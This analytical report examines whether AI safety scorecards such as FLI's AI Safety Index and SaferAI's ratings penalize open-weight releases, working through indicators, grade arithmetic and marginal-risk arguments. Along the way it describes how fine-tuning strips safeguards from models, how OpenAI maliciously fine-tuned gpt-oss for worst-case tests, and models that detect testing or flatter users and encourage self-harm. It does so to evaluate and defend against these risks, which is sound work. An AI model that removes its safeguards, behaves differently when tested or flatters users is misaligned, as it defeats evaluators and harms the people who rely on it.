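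The safety framework grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) followed a pattern similar to SaferAI's scores. Anthropic and OpenAI, which SaferAI had scored at 35% and 33%, both got a C. Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI, with scores from 18% to 22%, all got a D+. The reviewers might have reached the same grades without SaferAI's help, but because they had that help, their agreement adds little to SaferAI's finding.

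SaferAI's influence may have become less direct by the December 2025 edition. The Future of Life Institute (2025) kept SaferAI-style headings in its sheet on risk treatment, but replaced the percentages with descriptions of each company's framework alongside the requirements of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Reviewers using that sheet had to judge Meta's commitments themselves, though SaferAI's categories still shaped what they looked at.

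The July sheet also suggests that SaferAI's scores are less stable than they look. It gave Meta 90% for publishing its risk models, but the revised study gave Meta only 50% on the same criterion. Meta updated its framework in July 2025, which might explain some of the difference. But Anthropic's score on that criterion also fell, from 50% to 25%, and OpenAI's fell from 75% to 25%. Stricter scoring is therefore the more likely explanation, even though SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed over time and the criteria and weights stayed much the same.

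The shared material can't explain Meta's low overall grades in the Index, because safety frameworks are only one of six domains and among Meta's better ones. Without that domain, Meta's July 2025 average would have dropped from 1.06 to 0.97, and its overall grade from a D to a D-.

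## Who says scorecards penalize openness, and is weight release a fair thing to grade?

Mistral made the complaint most directly in its July 2026 statement to Axios. It said its business customers decide how to fine-tune and deploy its models, and can add the safety controls they need. It also objected to a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else, and said that "open, independently scrutinized models are the check on that concentration of power."

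That is an argument for open models, but it includes no example of a criterion that treats them unfairly. Mistral also hadn't answered FLI's survey, which included questions on topics, such as whistleblowing, that have little to do with openness. And because Mistral had just received an F, it had a reason to fault the grading.

Much earlier, Kahn (2024) had written in the Fortune article *Top AI labs aren’t doing enough to ensure AI is safe* that Meta's F in the first Index was "largely due to the fact it creates open models", since anyone with the weights can easily overcome a model's guardrails. Kahn seems to have meant this more to excuse Meta than to criticize the Index, and didn't attribute the explanation to FLI or its reviewers.

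Meta's domain grades offer little support for the claim that its low overall grade is largely due to its openness. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute gave Meta Fs for safety frameworks, existential safety and information sharing. In current harms, which covers a model's safeguards, Meta got a D, better than its overall grade. Meta's lack of a safety framework and its leaders' dismissal of extreme risks would have hurt a closed developer too. Still, reviewers could weight the evidence as they liked, so Meta's openness may have influenced some of the other grades.

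Meta doesn't appear to have complained publicly that either scorecard penalizes open release. Mark Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay made a case for open models similar to Mistral's, but it was about who should control advanced AI. Other defenders of open models have also criticized things other than scorecards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), for example, addresses public policy and argues that restricting access to weights could undermine safety. Such arguments still matter here because a bad grade for releasing weights would put some pressure on companies to stop.

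FLI hasn't answered Mistral in detail, but FLI's Max Tegmark and Sabina Nong, who led evidence gathering for the Index, discussed the pattern in the rankings with Krishan (2026) in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Krishan had noticed that the top four companies were American and had closed models, while Mistral and the Chinese open-weight developers were near the bottom. Both cautioned against drawing a simple conclusion from this, since xAI, a closed American developer, had scored about as badly as DeepSeek, an open Chinese one. Tegmark wondered whether the top three did well because they were American or because they were the richest and had worked on this the longest, but declined to speculate.

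The recommendations that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published with the grades are more informative about whether a particular indicator is unfair. FLI advised Mistral to publish a safety framework and governance structure, engage seriously with existential safety and improve its benchmark results. It advised DeepSeek and Z.ai, which also release weights, to publish frameworks, do more safety research of their own and set up whistleblower policies. It didn't ask any of the three to stop releasing weights. Reviewers may still have marked them down for doing so, but FLI evidently didn't consider it the main thing to fix.

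### Three versions of the complaint

The claim that scorecards penalize openness could mean that a scorecard explicitly marks companies down for releasing a model's weights, however carefully they tested the model. Anyone can check for such a criterion by reading the scorecard. It would be hard to defend, because it would penalize the release of a small, outdated model as much as the release of the most capable one in the world.

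A criterion could also require something that no open-weight developer can do, even if it never mentions weights. For example, a scorecard might give marks for monitoring all use of a model and suspending abusive accounts. Mistral could do this for customers of its own service, but not for people running downloaded copies.

A demand can be fair even if it is impossible to meet. A motorcycle can't protect its rider as well as a car does, so it should score lower in a rating of how well vehicles protect people in a crash. But it would be unfair to conclude from that score that the motorcycle's manufacturer was careless. The Future of Life Institute says its Index assesses "how responsibly" companies develop and deploy AI, so it is grading the companies rather than their products. It can reasonably mark a company down for giving up an important control only if doing so made the model meaningfully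 more dangerous.

Finally, open-weight developers might score lower on average even if every criterion were neutral. Without a safety framework, Mistral and DeepSeek, for example, would have scored badly even if their models had been closed. Differences in the companies' wealth, age and country could also produce a gap. A lower average is a reason to look for a biased criterion, but it doesn't show that one exists.

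The impossible demand deserves the most attention of the three, because one of the Index's 37 indicators is about protecting safeguards from fine-tuning. Whether it is fair to grade open-weight developers on that indicator depends on how much danger a release adds.

### Marginal risk and the case for openness

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and other tools already make possible. It is a subtraction:

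marginal risk = expected harm if the company releases the weights − expected harm if it doesn't

The risk without the release isn't zero, because someone who can't get one model may use another or search the web. Marginal risk can even be negative, if a release helps defenders more than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus, as of January 2025, that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk.

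In 2024, NTIA thought that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could already get from the internet. NTIA was unsure how much open models added to the risk of cyberattacks, partly because attackers already had free tools. If NTIA was right, the Llama models that Meta had released by then added little catastrophic risk, and an F for releasing them would have been hard to justify.

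Marginal risk is also a reason to treat releases differently. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends only light measures, such as simplified testing, for a model well below the best closed ones. It recommends standard tests for a model that matches them, and the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards for one that exceeds them. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, so it isn't a neutral source, but the principle seems sound. A criterion that recorded only whether Meta had published the weights would treat the small Muse Glimmer and the far larger Muse Spark Open alike.

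A scorecard might also overlook how a release helps safety. An outside tester can find bad behaviour in a closed model, but can't establish how bad the model could become. With the weights, a tester can alter the model and better estimate the worst case. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the frontier. The Index's indicator on supporting outside safety research could give a company some credit for this.

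Open weights can do more than help defenders against cyberattacks, as in Hugging Face's case. Tse and colleagues say they also let people adapt a model to languages and professions that commercial developers neglect, and make it easier for new competitors to enter the market.

A safety scorecard needn't count all of these benefits. It doesn't have to reward a model for being useful, just as a crash rating doesn't reward a car for being cheap. But it should count benefits that reduce risk, such as outside testing and better cyberdefence, or it will overestimate the net danger of a release.

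Mistral also raises the problem of concentrated power. If a few companies control the most capable AI, everyone else depends on their judgement and is exposed to their mistakes. Many people would call that a safety problem, but none of the Index's 37 indicators is mainly about it. It would be hard to grade, though, because FLI's reviewers couldn't easily tell how much a given release disperses power, and any company could claim credit for doing so.

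Closed models share some of the weaknesses of open ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research in which as few as ten training examples compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's API. The attack also worked on Meta's Llama 2. Restricting the release of weights therefore wouldn't fix the underlying weakness in safety training.

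This is a good argument for grading every company on how well its safeguards survive fine-tuning, whether or not it publishes weights. It doesn't show that open-weight and closed models are equally risky, since a closed developer keeps some control over fine-tuning. The developer can screen the data customers submit, although Casper and colleagues note that attackers can disguise harmful data, and it can stop offering fine-tuning altogether.

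Another disagreement is about loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways its developers can't stop. Tse and colleagues left this risk out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. If they are right, a company's openness shouldn't affect its grade for existential safety. FLI's reviewers may disagree, since nobody can shut down every copy of a downloaded model.

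### Why a release might deserve a lower grade

A closed developer can correct its mistakes. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

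A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it can't take them back once they're out, so uncertainty about how dangerous a model is favours waiting. The reason to wait is stronger for more capable models.

Tamper-resistant safeguards would make release less risky, but the existing ones are weak. Researchers who invent a safeguard often report that it withstands thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same kinds of safeguards, the best last only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

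Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because fine-tuning can't easily add knowledge that a model never had. Some models trained this way have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and one filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. But a model that knew little about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain how well any of these protections would work against real attacks.

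If a scorecard gave full marks only for safeguards that nobody could remove, every open-weight developer would fail, and the criterion would hardly distinguish a careful company from a careless one. Giving partial credit for filtering training data or making attacks harder could show the difference.

Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Nobody monitors downloaded copies, so both the harm and the benefits are hard to measure.

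The biggest change since NTIA's report is in what models can do. By August 2025, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed model, as "High" capability in biology, its category for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run.

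Open models probably won't be far behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the gap at less than a year and shrinking, and the 2026 edition put it at about a year. Both are estimates of general ability, and the gap may be different for hacking or biology. If it is similar, open-weight developers could have models with Mythos-like abilities by about mid-2027. NTIA's finding that models added little to what people could find online was reasonable in 2024, but it can't be used to justify a release today.

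Marginal risk depends on what an attacker can actually get, so pointing to an equally capable closed model also isn't enough to show that an open release adds little risk. If the closed model's safeguards and monitoring mostly work, the open model adds a lot of risk, because it gives people the same abilities without the safeguards.

Assessing marginal risk one release at a time can also miss small increases that add up. If each of ten releases is only 5% better at some dangerous task than the best open model before it, the tenth will be 63% better than the best open model at the start. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to periodically review the trend across releases, as well as each release on its own.

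### Grading how a company decided to release

A scorecard could grade how a company decided whether to release a model's weights, rather than penalizing every release or ignoring them all. A company would gain marks for finding out how dangerous its model could become in other people's hands, setting a limit in advance, and opening access gradually. It would lose marks for publishing a very capable model without taking these steps.

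The most important step is to test an altered version of the model. Ordinary safety tests show how the model behaves as released, including what it refuses. An attacker will remove the refusals and may also train the model to be better at harmful tasks, so the company should do the same before release and measure the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* agrees that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider malicious fine-tuning, but says researchers still don't know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

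The company then needs to decide what result would stop the release. Tse and colleagues argue that this limit should be lower for an open model than for a closed one, because more people can alter it and nobody supervises its use. They weigh those factors and the model's abilities against how well society could cope with the harm. For instance, a model might become safer to release once companies that make DNA to order check what customers request. This is sensible, but the framework relies on an overall judgement rather than a formula, so two graders could disagree about whether a company had set its limit in the right place.

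Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A model can go straight to full release if its risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone maliciously alters the model. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the company should restrict access or release the model in stages. If the model crosses a red line, the company should suspend the release.

They offer Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, as an example of opening a model in stages. Because the model had both harmful and beneficial uses, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access, offered the model through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai helped write this account, so outsiders should want more evidence about what the partners found. FLI couldn't have credited Z.ai for any of this in its July 2026 Index, because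 it had stopped collecting evidence in June.

Opening a model in stages gives a company time to find problems while it can still stop. It doesn't make the last step reversible.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The best-documented example of worst-case testing comes from OpenAI, which released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, which is a question about absolute risk. It also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, which is a question about marginal risk.

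*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to answer them. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could alter a model extensively but couldn't build one like it from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's training methods. They got the model to comply with almost all unsafe requests while keeping its general abilities. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible at biology and another at hacking.

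The researchers compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High threshold. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. The altered model answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 overall.

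The hacking results were less worrying. The extra training improved the model's performance slightly at most, and the model still scored below o3. No model could complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided. The researchers thought most failures had little to do with cybersecurity knowledge. The model managed its time badly, for example, or gave up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model didn't reach High capability in either area.

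On the second question, Wallace and colleagues found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. In SecureBio's tests, the altered gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1, but two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI concluded that with these available, gpt-oss didn't significantly advance what open models could do.

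So the measured marginal risk of gpt-oss fell because other companies had released their models, although gpt-oss hadn't become safer. If every company reasons this way, each can justify its release by pointing to the last one. Wallace and colleagues recognised this danger and advised developers to consider absolute risk too. A scorecard that graded only marginal risk would favour companies that released after their competitors.

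OpenAI also let outsiders review its method. SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent, and listed those it hadn't adopted.

OpenAI's tests could have overestimated or underestimated the risk of releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI didn't put the rival models through the same hostile training, so it probably underestimated their abilities and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But it used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a real attacker might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI did. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biology out of the model's original training data, and didn't test the effect of adding it back. The filtering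 may not have mattered much, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without the same reduction in biological data.

A grader using this approach should give OpenAI high marks for testing an altered model, comparing it with a threshold and publishing the results. The grader should give lower marks for independence, because OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged whether the model passed. Few other open-weight developers would do as well, since Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Meta would earn some credit for saying that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in the company's safety framework, and more if it showed that a maliciously altered version also met them.

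### Objections to grading the decision

Small developers could complain that this approach favours rich companies. OpenAI simulated an attacker with millions of dollars to spend, and a university or start-up couldn't afford to do that for every model. Scorecards should ask for expensive tests only when a model is close to the frontier. That would excuse most small developers and wouldn't be much of a burden for Meta.

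People who worry more about open release object instead that a test covers only the attacks known at the time. Methods for improving a finished model keep getting better, and the weights will still be available when they do. Tse and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so even a careful company may underestimate what its model can do. The obvious response is to set the limit well below the point of real danger, but nobody has worked out how far below.

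Open release at least makes a company's claims easier to check. Once the weights are public, FLI, SaferAI or anyone else with enough money and skill can alter the model and repeat the worst-case tests. With a closed model, they would need the developer's permission. If the tests showed that the company had underestimated the danger, FLI and SaferAI could lower its grade, but the company couldn't take the model back.

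## Which criteria count weight release, and how much can they move Meta's grade?

Only one of the 37 indicators in the July 2026 AI Safety Index counts releasing a model's weights against a company. It concerns protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, and it makes up less than 2% of the overall score if reviewers weight the indicators in each domain equally. Two other indicators give companies some credit for releasing weights. SaferAI can't penalize a release directly because it grades only what companies write in their safety frameworks.

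The table sorts the indicators in the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index by how they affect a company that publishes its flagship model's weights. The shares assume that all indicators within a domain count equally. Reviewers can weight them differently, so the shares describe the Index's design better than they describe any actual grade.

| Effect of releasing weights | Indicators | Share of overall score |
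| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts against the company | Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning | 2% |
| Makes full marks harder to earn | Watermarking; major safety incidents and response; risk treatment | 8% |
| Earns some credit | User privacy; supporting external safety research | 6% |
| No direct effect | The other 31 | 84% |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, the indicator on military use is in the last row because it is mainly about what a company itself supplies and whom it works with, even though an open-weight developer can't stop an army from downloading its model. The four benchmark indicators are also in the last row because they measure how a model behaves with its refusals in place. If anything, this helps open-weight developers, since the score doesn't depend on how easily someone could remove those refusals.

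Defenders of open models could reasonably object that developers get no credit for publishing weights under any of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain. The topics covered include system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to its model), incident reports and voluntary commitments.

### The fine-tuning indicator

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute called this indicator "Fine-tuning protections" and gave reviewers only a line or two about each company. It recorded that Meta had released the weights of its flagship model, Llama 3.1 405B. Google DeepMind, xAI and Zhipu AI had released weights only for smaller models. Anthropic and OpenAI let customers fine-tune certain models but kept the weights private.

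That year, the reviewers explicitly objected to Meta's policy of publishing the weights of its frontier models, because malicious users could easily remove the safeguards and use the models to cause harm. The Future of Life Institute reported no such criticism of the three companies that had released smaller models, so the reviewers seem to have cared about how capable the released model was.

In the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute used a fuller definition, asking whether companies stop people from removing safety measures through fine-tuning. It distinguished fine-tuning on a company's own service, where filters keep working, from releasing the full weights without tamper-resistant safeguards. In its rationale, it said that companies releasing full weights "enable malicious actors to strip all safety protections". It recorded that Meta had fully released its frontier model,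 Llama 4 Maverick, without such safeguards. It made similar entries for DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, and the panel criticized all three for amplifying risks.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) kept the indicator as one of seven in the current harms domain. By July 2026 the institute had softened the rationale slightly, saying that releasing weights "may allow" malicious actors to remove safety mechanisms. Meta's flagship was by then the closed Muse Spark. Meta's entry said that its frontier weights were protected and that it had previously released Llama models without tamper-resistant safeguards.

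Because existing tamper-resistant safeguards are weak, the indicator in practice penalizes release, however careful the company is. A company that tested a maliciously altered version of its model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, might get credit for the test, but only in the risk assessment domain.

The indicator may also be too generous to closed developers. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute told reviewers that supervised fine-tuning "preserves core safety guardrails". But its July 2025 grading sheet had cited *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by Qi and colleagues (2023), which reported the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Such an attack may disable the refusals trained into a model, even if the filters the company runs outside the model keep working.

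The 2026 entries are also uneven. The Future of Life Institute noted that older or less capable open models from Meta, xAI and Alibaba Cloud lacked tamper-resistant safeguards. It made no such comment about OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma models, although it had made one about Gemma in July 2025. This probably had little effect on the grades, but a reviewer comparing the entries could have thought Meta was less careful with its open models than OpenAI or Google.

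### Credit for releasing weights

The user privacy indicator partly offsets the fine-tuning one. In 2024 it was mainly about whether companies trained their models on users' conversations. Meta did, but the Future of Life Institute pointed out that people could avoid this because the weights were freely available.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute made private hosting a separate part of the indicator, with a row showing whether users could host each company's frontier weights themselves. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI each got a "Yes". The panel acknowledged that self-hosting gives the highest level of privacy. Within the same domain, it criticized Meta for releasing its weights and credited it for making private hosting possible. These judgments are consistent because a release can increase both privacy and misuse.

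Meta's privacy entry for July 2026 looks like a mistake. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) appears to have again answered "Yes" for Meta on whether frontier weights were available for private hosting, this time naming Muse Spark. But the fine-tuning table two pages earlier lists Meta's frontier weights as protected. The fine-tuning entry is correct, because nobody outside Meta could download Muse Spark. FLI may have carried over its 2025 answer. If reviewers took both tables at face value, Meta got credit for open weights in the privacy table and for closed weights in the fine-tuning table.

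The indicator on supporting external safety research, which covers mentorships, funding, model access and collaboration, also gives some credit for openness. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute said the existential safety domain counted releasing weights as support for outside research. Two reviewers questioned this because releasing frontier systems' weights might do more harm than good.

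The 2024 edition had another indicator of this kind in its risk assessment domain, covering outside researchers' access to models after release. For Meta, the Future of Life Institute noted that researchers could use the weights. The indicator was one of six in its domain, so it made up 1/36 of the overall score if domains, and indicators within each domain, counted equally, compared with 1/54 for fine-tuning protections. Risk assessment was also Meta's best domain that year, with a score of 1.50.

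A rough calculation suggests that the credit and the penalty in the July 2026 edition nearly cancel out on paper. Suppose private hosting is worth half of the privacy indicator, and access to models a quarter of the external research indicator. Then the credit available for releasing weights is:

1/108 + 1/96 = 2.0% of the overall score

The fine-tuning indicator is worth 1/54, or 1.9%. Reviewers probably didn't weigh the pros and cons of weight release equally, though. FLI's summaries of their comments contain more criticism of weight release than praise, and Meta has always had an F for existential safety, so any credit in that category can't have been large.

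### Criteria that are harder to meet after a release

A company can watermark the output of its own service, but someone running downloaded weights may be able to leave the watermark out. Google's SynthID, for instance, marks text by influencing which words or word fragments the model selects while it runs. An open-weight developer therefore can't promise that all text from its model will carry a mark.

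This doesn't seem to have hurt open-weight developers much. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered "Yes" on watermarking for DeepSeek and Z.ai, because Chinese law requires them to label AI-generated content. It didn't mark them down for copies running elsewhere. For Meta, FLI reported finding no text watermark, which would be a weakness in a closed model too.

The indicator on major incidents raises a similar problem. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it could quickly return a model to an earlier version worldwide. An open-weight developer could do that only on its own service. But FLI listed "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" among the strengths of Z.ai, which had released its flagship's weights. Reviewers evidently gave a company credit for what it could do, even if it couldn't reach every copy of its model.

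The third indicator that is harder for open-weight developers is risk treatment, from SaferAI's rubric. Part of it is containment, which means keeping control of a model, including protecting its weights from theft. A company that gives its weights away may seem unable to score well on containment.

A company that releases weights can still score well on containment, because it can publish its less dangerous models and commit in its framework to locking up any model that crosses a threshold. In the June 2025 scores that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers, Meta, whose flagship was open, had 75% for describing in words the containment that each level of danger would require. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had 75%, while OpenAI and xAI, whose flagships were closed, had 10%.

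Meta did worse on the matching criterion for numerical containment thresholds, where it scored zero and Google DeepMind 50%. But the two criteria together make up only 1.7% of SaferAI's overall score:

0.25 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.017

Matching Google DeepMind on both would have added about 0.4 percentage points to Meta's total.

Deployment safeguards and monitoring are probably harder for an open-weight developer because it can't control downloaded copies. Meta still scored 63% for monitoring new risks after release.

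The June 2025 scores also limit how much openness could have lowered Meta's grade through risk treatment as a whole. The Future of Life Institute listed Meta at 19% on that dimension and Anthropic, the leader, at 40%. Closing that gap would have added 5.25 points to Meta's overall score of 26%, still leaving it behind OpenAI at 34% and Anthropic at 36%. Openness can't explain all of the gap, since xAI scored only 18% for risk treatment and Google DeepMind 23%.

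### How much the current harms domain could change Meta's grade

Because the Index averages six domains equally, a change of one point in current harms changes the overall score by a sixth of a point. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute gave Meta 1.18 for current harms and Anthropic 2.83, the highest score. If Meta had scored as well as Anthropic, its overall score would have risen by:

(2.83 − 1.18) ÷ 6 = 0.275

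That would have raised Meta's score from 0.65 to about 0.93, a D-. Even a perfect 4.3 for current harms would have raised it only to 1.17, a D.

These changes are probably larger than any penalty for openness, because the domain's eight other indicators also affected the grade. In one benchmark, for example, Anthropic's model refused 93% of the harmful requests and Meta's refused 59%. The table therefore also shows a smaller change, which assumes that only the fine-tuning indicator rises, from an F to an A+, and that reviewers weight all the domain's indicators equally.

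| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indicators in current harms | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning indicator's share of overall score | 1/54 | 1/48 | 1/42 |
| Meta's actual overall score | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) |
| If the fine-tuning indicator rose from F to A+ | 0.73 (D-) | 1.14 (D) | 1.20 (D) |
| If Meta matched Anthropic in current harms | 0.93 (D-) | 1.25 (D) | 1.28 (D) |
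| If Meta had a perfect score in current harms | 1.17 (D) | 1.50 (D+) | 1.59 (D+) |

The 2024 result best supports the complaint that scorecards penalize open release. Meta was 0.05 short of a D-, so raising one of the 42 indicators from an F to a B- could have lifted it out of the failing grades. It would still have come last, because xAI scored 0.75.

A comparison with OpenAI suggests that the reviewers held Meta's openness against it. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 1.68 for current harms, half a point more than Meta, although OpenAI's model was easier to jailbreak. In one test, OpenAI's model had 67 violations and Meta's had 10. In another, 4.1% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's model and 1.9% against Meta's. Meta also did better on carbon offsets. The two companies were close on the trustworthiness benchmark, and OpenAI's model refused harmful requests slightly more often.

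OpenAI had some advantages unrelated to weights. It labelled its generated images, though users could easily remove the labels, and it said it respected websites' instructions to web crawlers. But these seem too minor to explain the whole half-point, given how badly its model did against jailbreaks. If openness explains the whole half-point, Meta would have scored about 0.73 overall without the penalty. So Kahn's explanation in Fortune that Meta got an F largely because of its open models may be right in a narrow sense. Openness could have made the difference between an F and a D-, but Meta's score would have been low even without the penalty.

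In both 2025 editions, Meta would have kept its overall D even with Anthropic's score for current harms. Its benchmark results in July 2025 were also poor enough to explain much of its D+ for current harms. The Future of Life Institute reported that Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest overall trustworthiness score of the seven models tested. In a test of AI agents, a larger share of attacks succeeded against Maverick than against any of the other three models. In a separate test by the networking equipment maker Cisco, automated attacks on the older Llama 3.1 succeeded 96% of the time.

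Meta's rank was more sensitive to the fine-tuning indicator than its letter grade was. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 scores, Meta was 0.07 behind fourth place, so raising that indicator from an F to an A+ would have moved it into fourth.

The Future of Life Institute published only letter grades for the domains in July 2026, so the calculation is less exact. Meta got a D- for current harms and Anthropic got a B-. Matching Anthropic's grade would have raised Meta's overall score from 1.32 to between 1.60 and 1.70, and a C- starts at 1.7. But little of the gap between the two companies' grades could come from weight release, because Meta's flagship model was closed. If a reviewer had still given Meta an F for fine-tuning because of its older Llama models, changing that to an A+ would have added only 0.08 to Meta's overall score, leaving it with a D+.

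### Signs of a penalty in other domains

These calculations assume that a penalty for releasing weights would appear only in the current harms grade. But a reviewer who thought Meta reckless for publishing its weights could have given it lower grades for governance or existential safety too.

Explaining Meta's D- for governance in 2024, the Future of Life Institute wrote that the open-source release of advanced models had enabled misuse, "further undermining accountability". None of the ten governance indicators was about releasing weights, so at least one reviewer had apparently brought the issue in from outside them, as the instructions allowed.

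Openness also affected what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) expected in risk assessment. Meta had run trials to see whether its model helped people plan chemical or biological attacks, or carry out cyberattacks. FLI commented that Meta's descriptions of these trials didn't mention removing the model's safeguards first, a step it considered critical for an open-weight model. Meta could have met that expectation without giving up open release.

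In the 2024 section on existential safety, however, the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers thought Meta's open approach might reduce some risks from concentrated power and from one set of values becoming permanently entrenched. Mistral makes a similar argument for open models. This view can't have raised Meta's grade much, because the company scored only 0.17 in that domain.

The Future of Life Institute's advice to Meta changed during 2025. In July it recommended that Meta invest much more in safety research, "especially tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models", which Meta could have done while remaining an open developer. In December it advised Meta to build a culture that took frontier risks more seriously, including by being more cautious about releasing weights. It did not give this advice to DeepSeek or Z.ai, which also published weights.

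The December wording treated Meta's releases as evidence of the company's attitude to risk, which could affect a reviewer's view of Meta in almost any domain. But Meta's leaders had also publicly dismissed extreme risks, so reviewers had other reasons to criticize its culture, and their comments don't show how much each reason counted.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 summaries of reviewers' comments contain no criticism of releasing weights, in any domain or about any company. Reviewers may have said more than the institute published, but they had plenty of opportunity to criticize the practice, since DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all had open-weight flagship models at the time.

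The published scores at least show how large a hidden penalty would have to be. If openness had lowered Meta's 2024 grades by a full letter in both current harms and governance, the two domains where reviewers criticized it for releasing weights, its overall score without that penalty would have been about 0.98, a D-. To explain why Meta scored 0.90 below Google DeepMind, openness would have to have lowered its grade by nearly a full letter in each of the six domains. That is hard to believe for safety frameworks, because Meta had not yet published anything in that domain for the reviewers to grade.

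## Do open-weight developers score lower, and did Meta's grade rise when it closed its flagship?

Companies with open-weight flagships score lower on average in the AI Safety Index, and Meta's overall score rose after its flagship became a closed model. Weight release probably explains only a small part of the gap or the rise. Most of the gap between companies is in domains that have little to do with weights, and Meta's grade fell in the domain where closing its flagship should have helped most.

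### Open and closed developers in July 2026

In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 scores, the three companies with open-weight flagships averaged 0.56 (Z.ai got 0.88, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33), while the six with closed flagships averaged 1.63. Only three of the 84 ways to pick three companies out of nine, including the actual one, give a mean of 0.56 or lower, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this wide. But companies don't decide at random whether to publish their weights, so something else the three have in common could be the cause.

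One possible reason for the gap is that none of the three open-weight developers had published a safety framework, while five of the six closed developers had. DeepSeek and Mistral also didn't answer FLI's survey. Nine companies are too few to separate these effects statistically, but the domain grades give some idea of where the gap comes from. FLI published only letter grades for the domains, so the averages below are approximate and use the lowest score that earns each letter.

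| Domain | Closed flagships (6) | Open flagships (3) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety frameworks | 1.73 | 0.23 | 1.50 |
| Risk assessment | 1.48 | 0.00 | 1.48 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.45 | 0.00 | 1.45 |
| Information sharing | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Current harms | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Existential safety | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

If weight release were the main reason for the low scores, the gap should be widest in current harms, the domain that includes the indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning. But the gap there is only about half as wide as in safety frameworks, risk assessment or governance. It is even smaller in existential safety, but that is because half of the closed developers also failed that domain and the rest got no higher than a D+.

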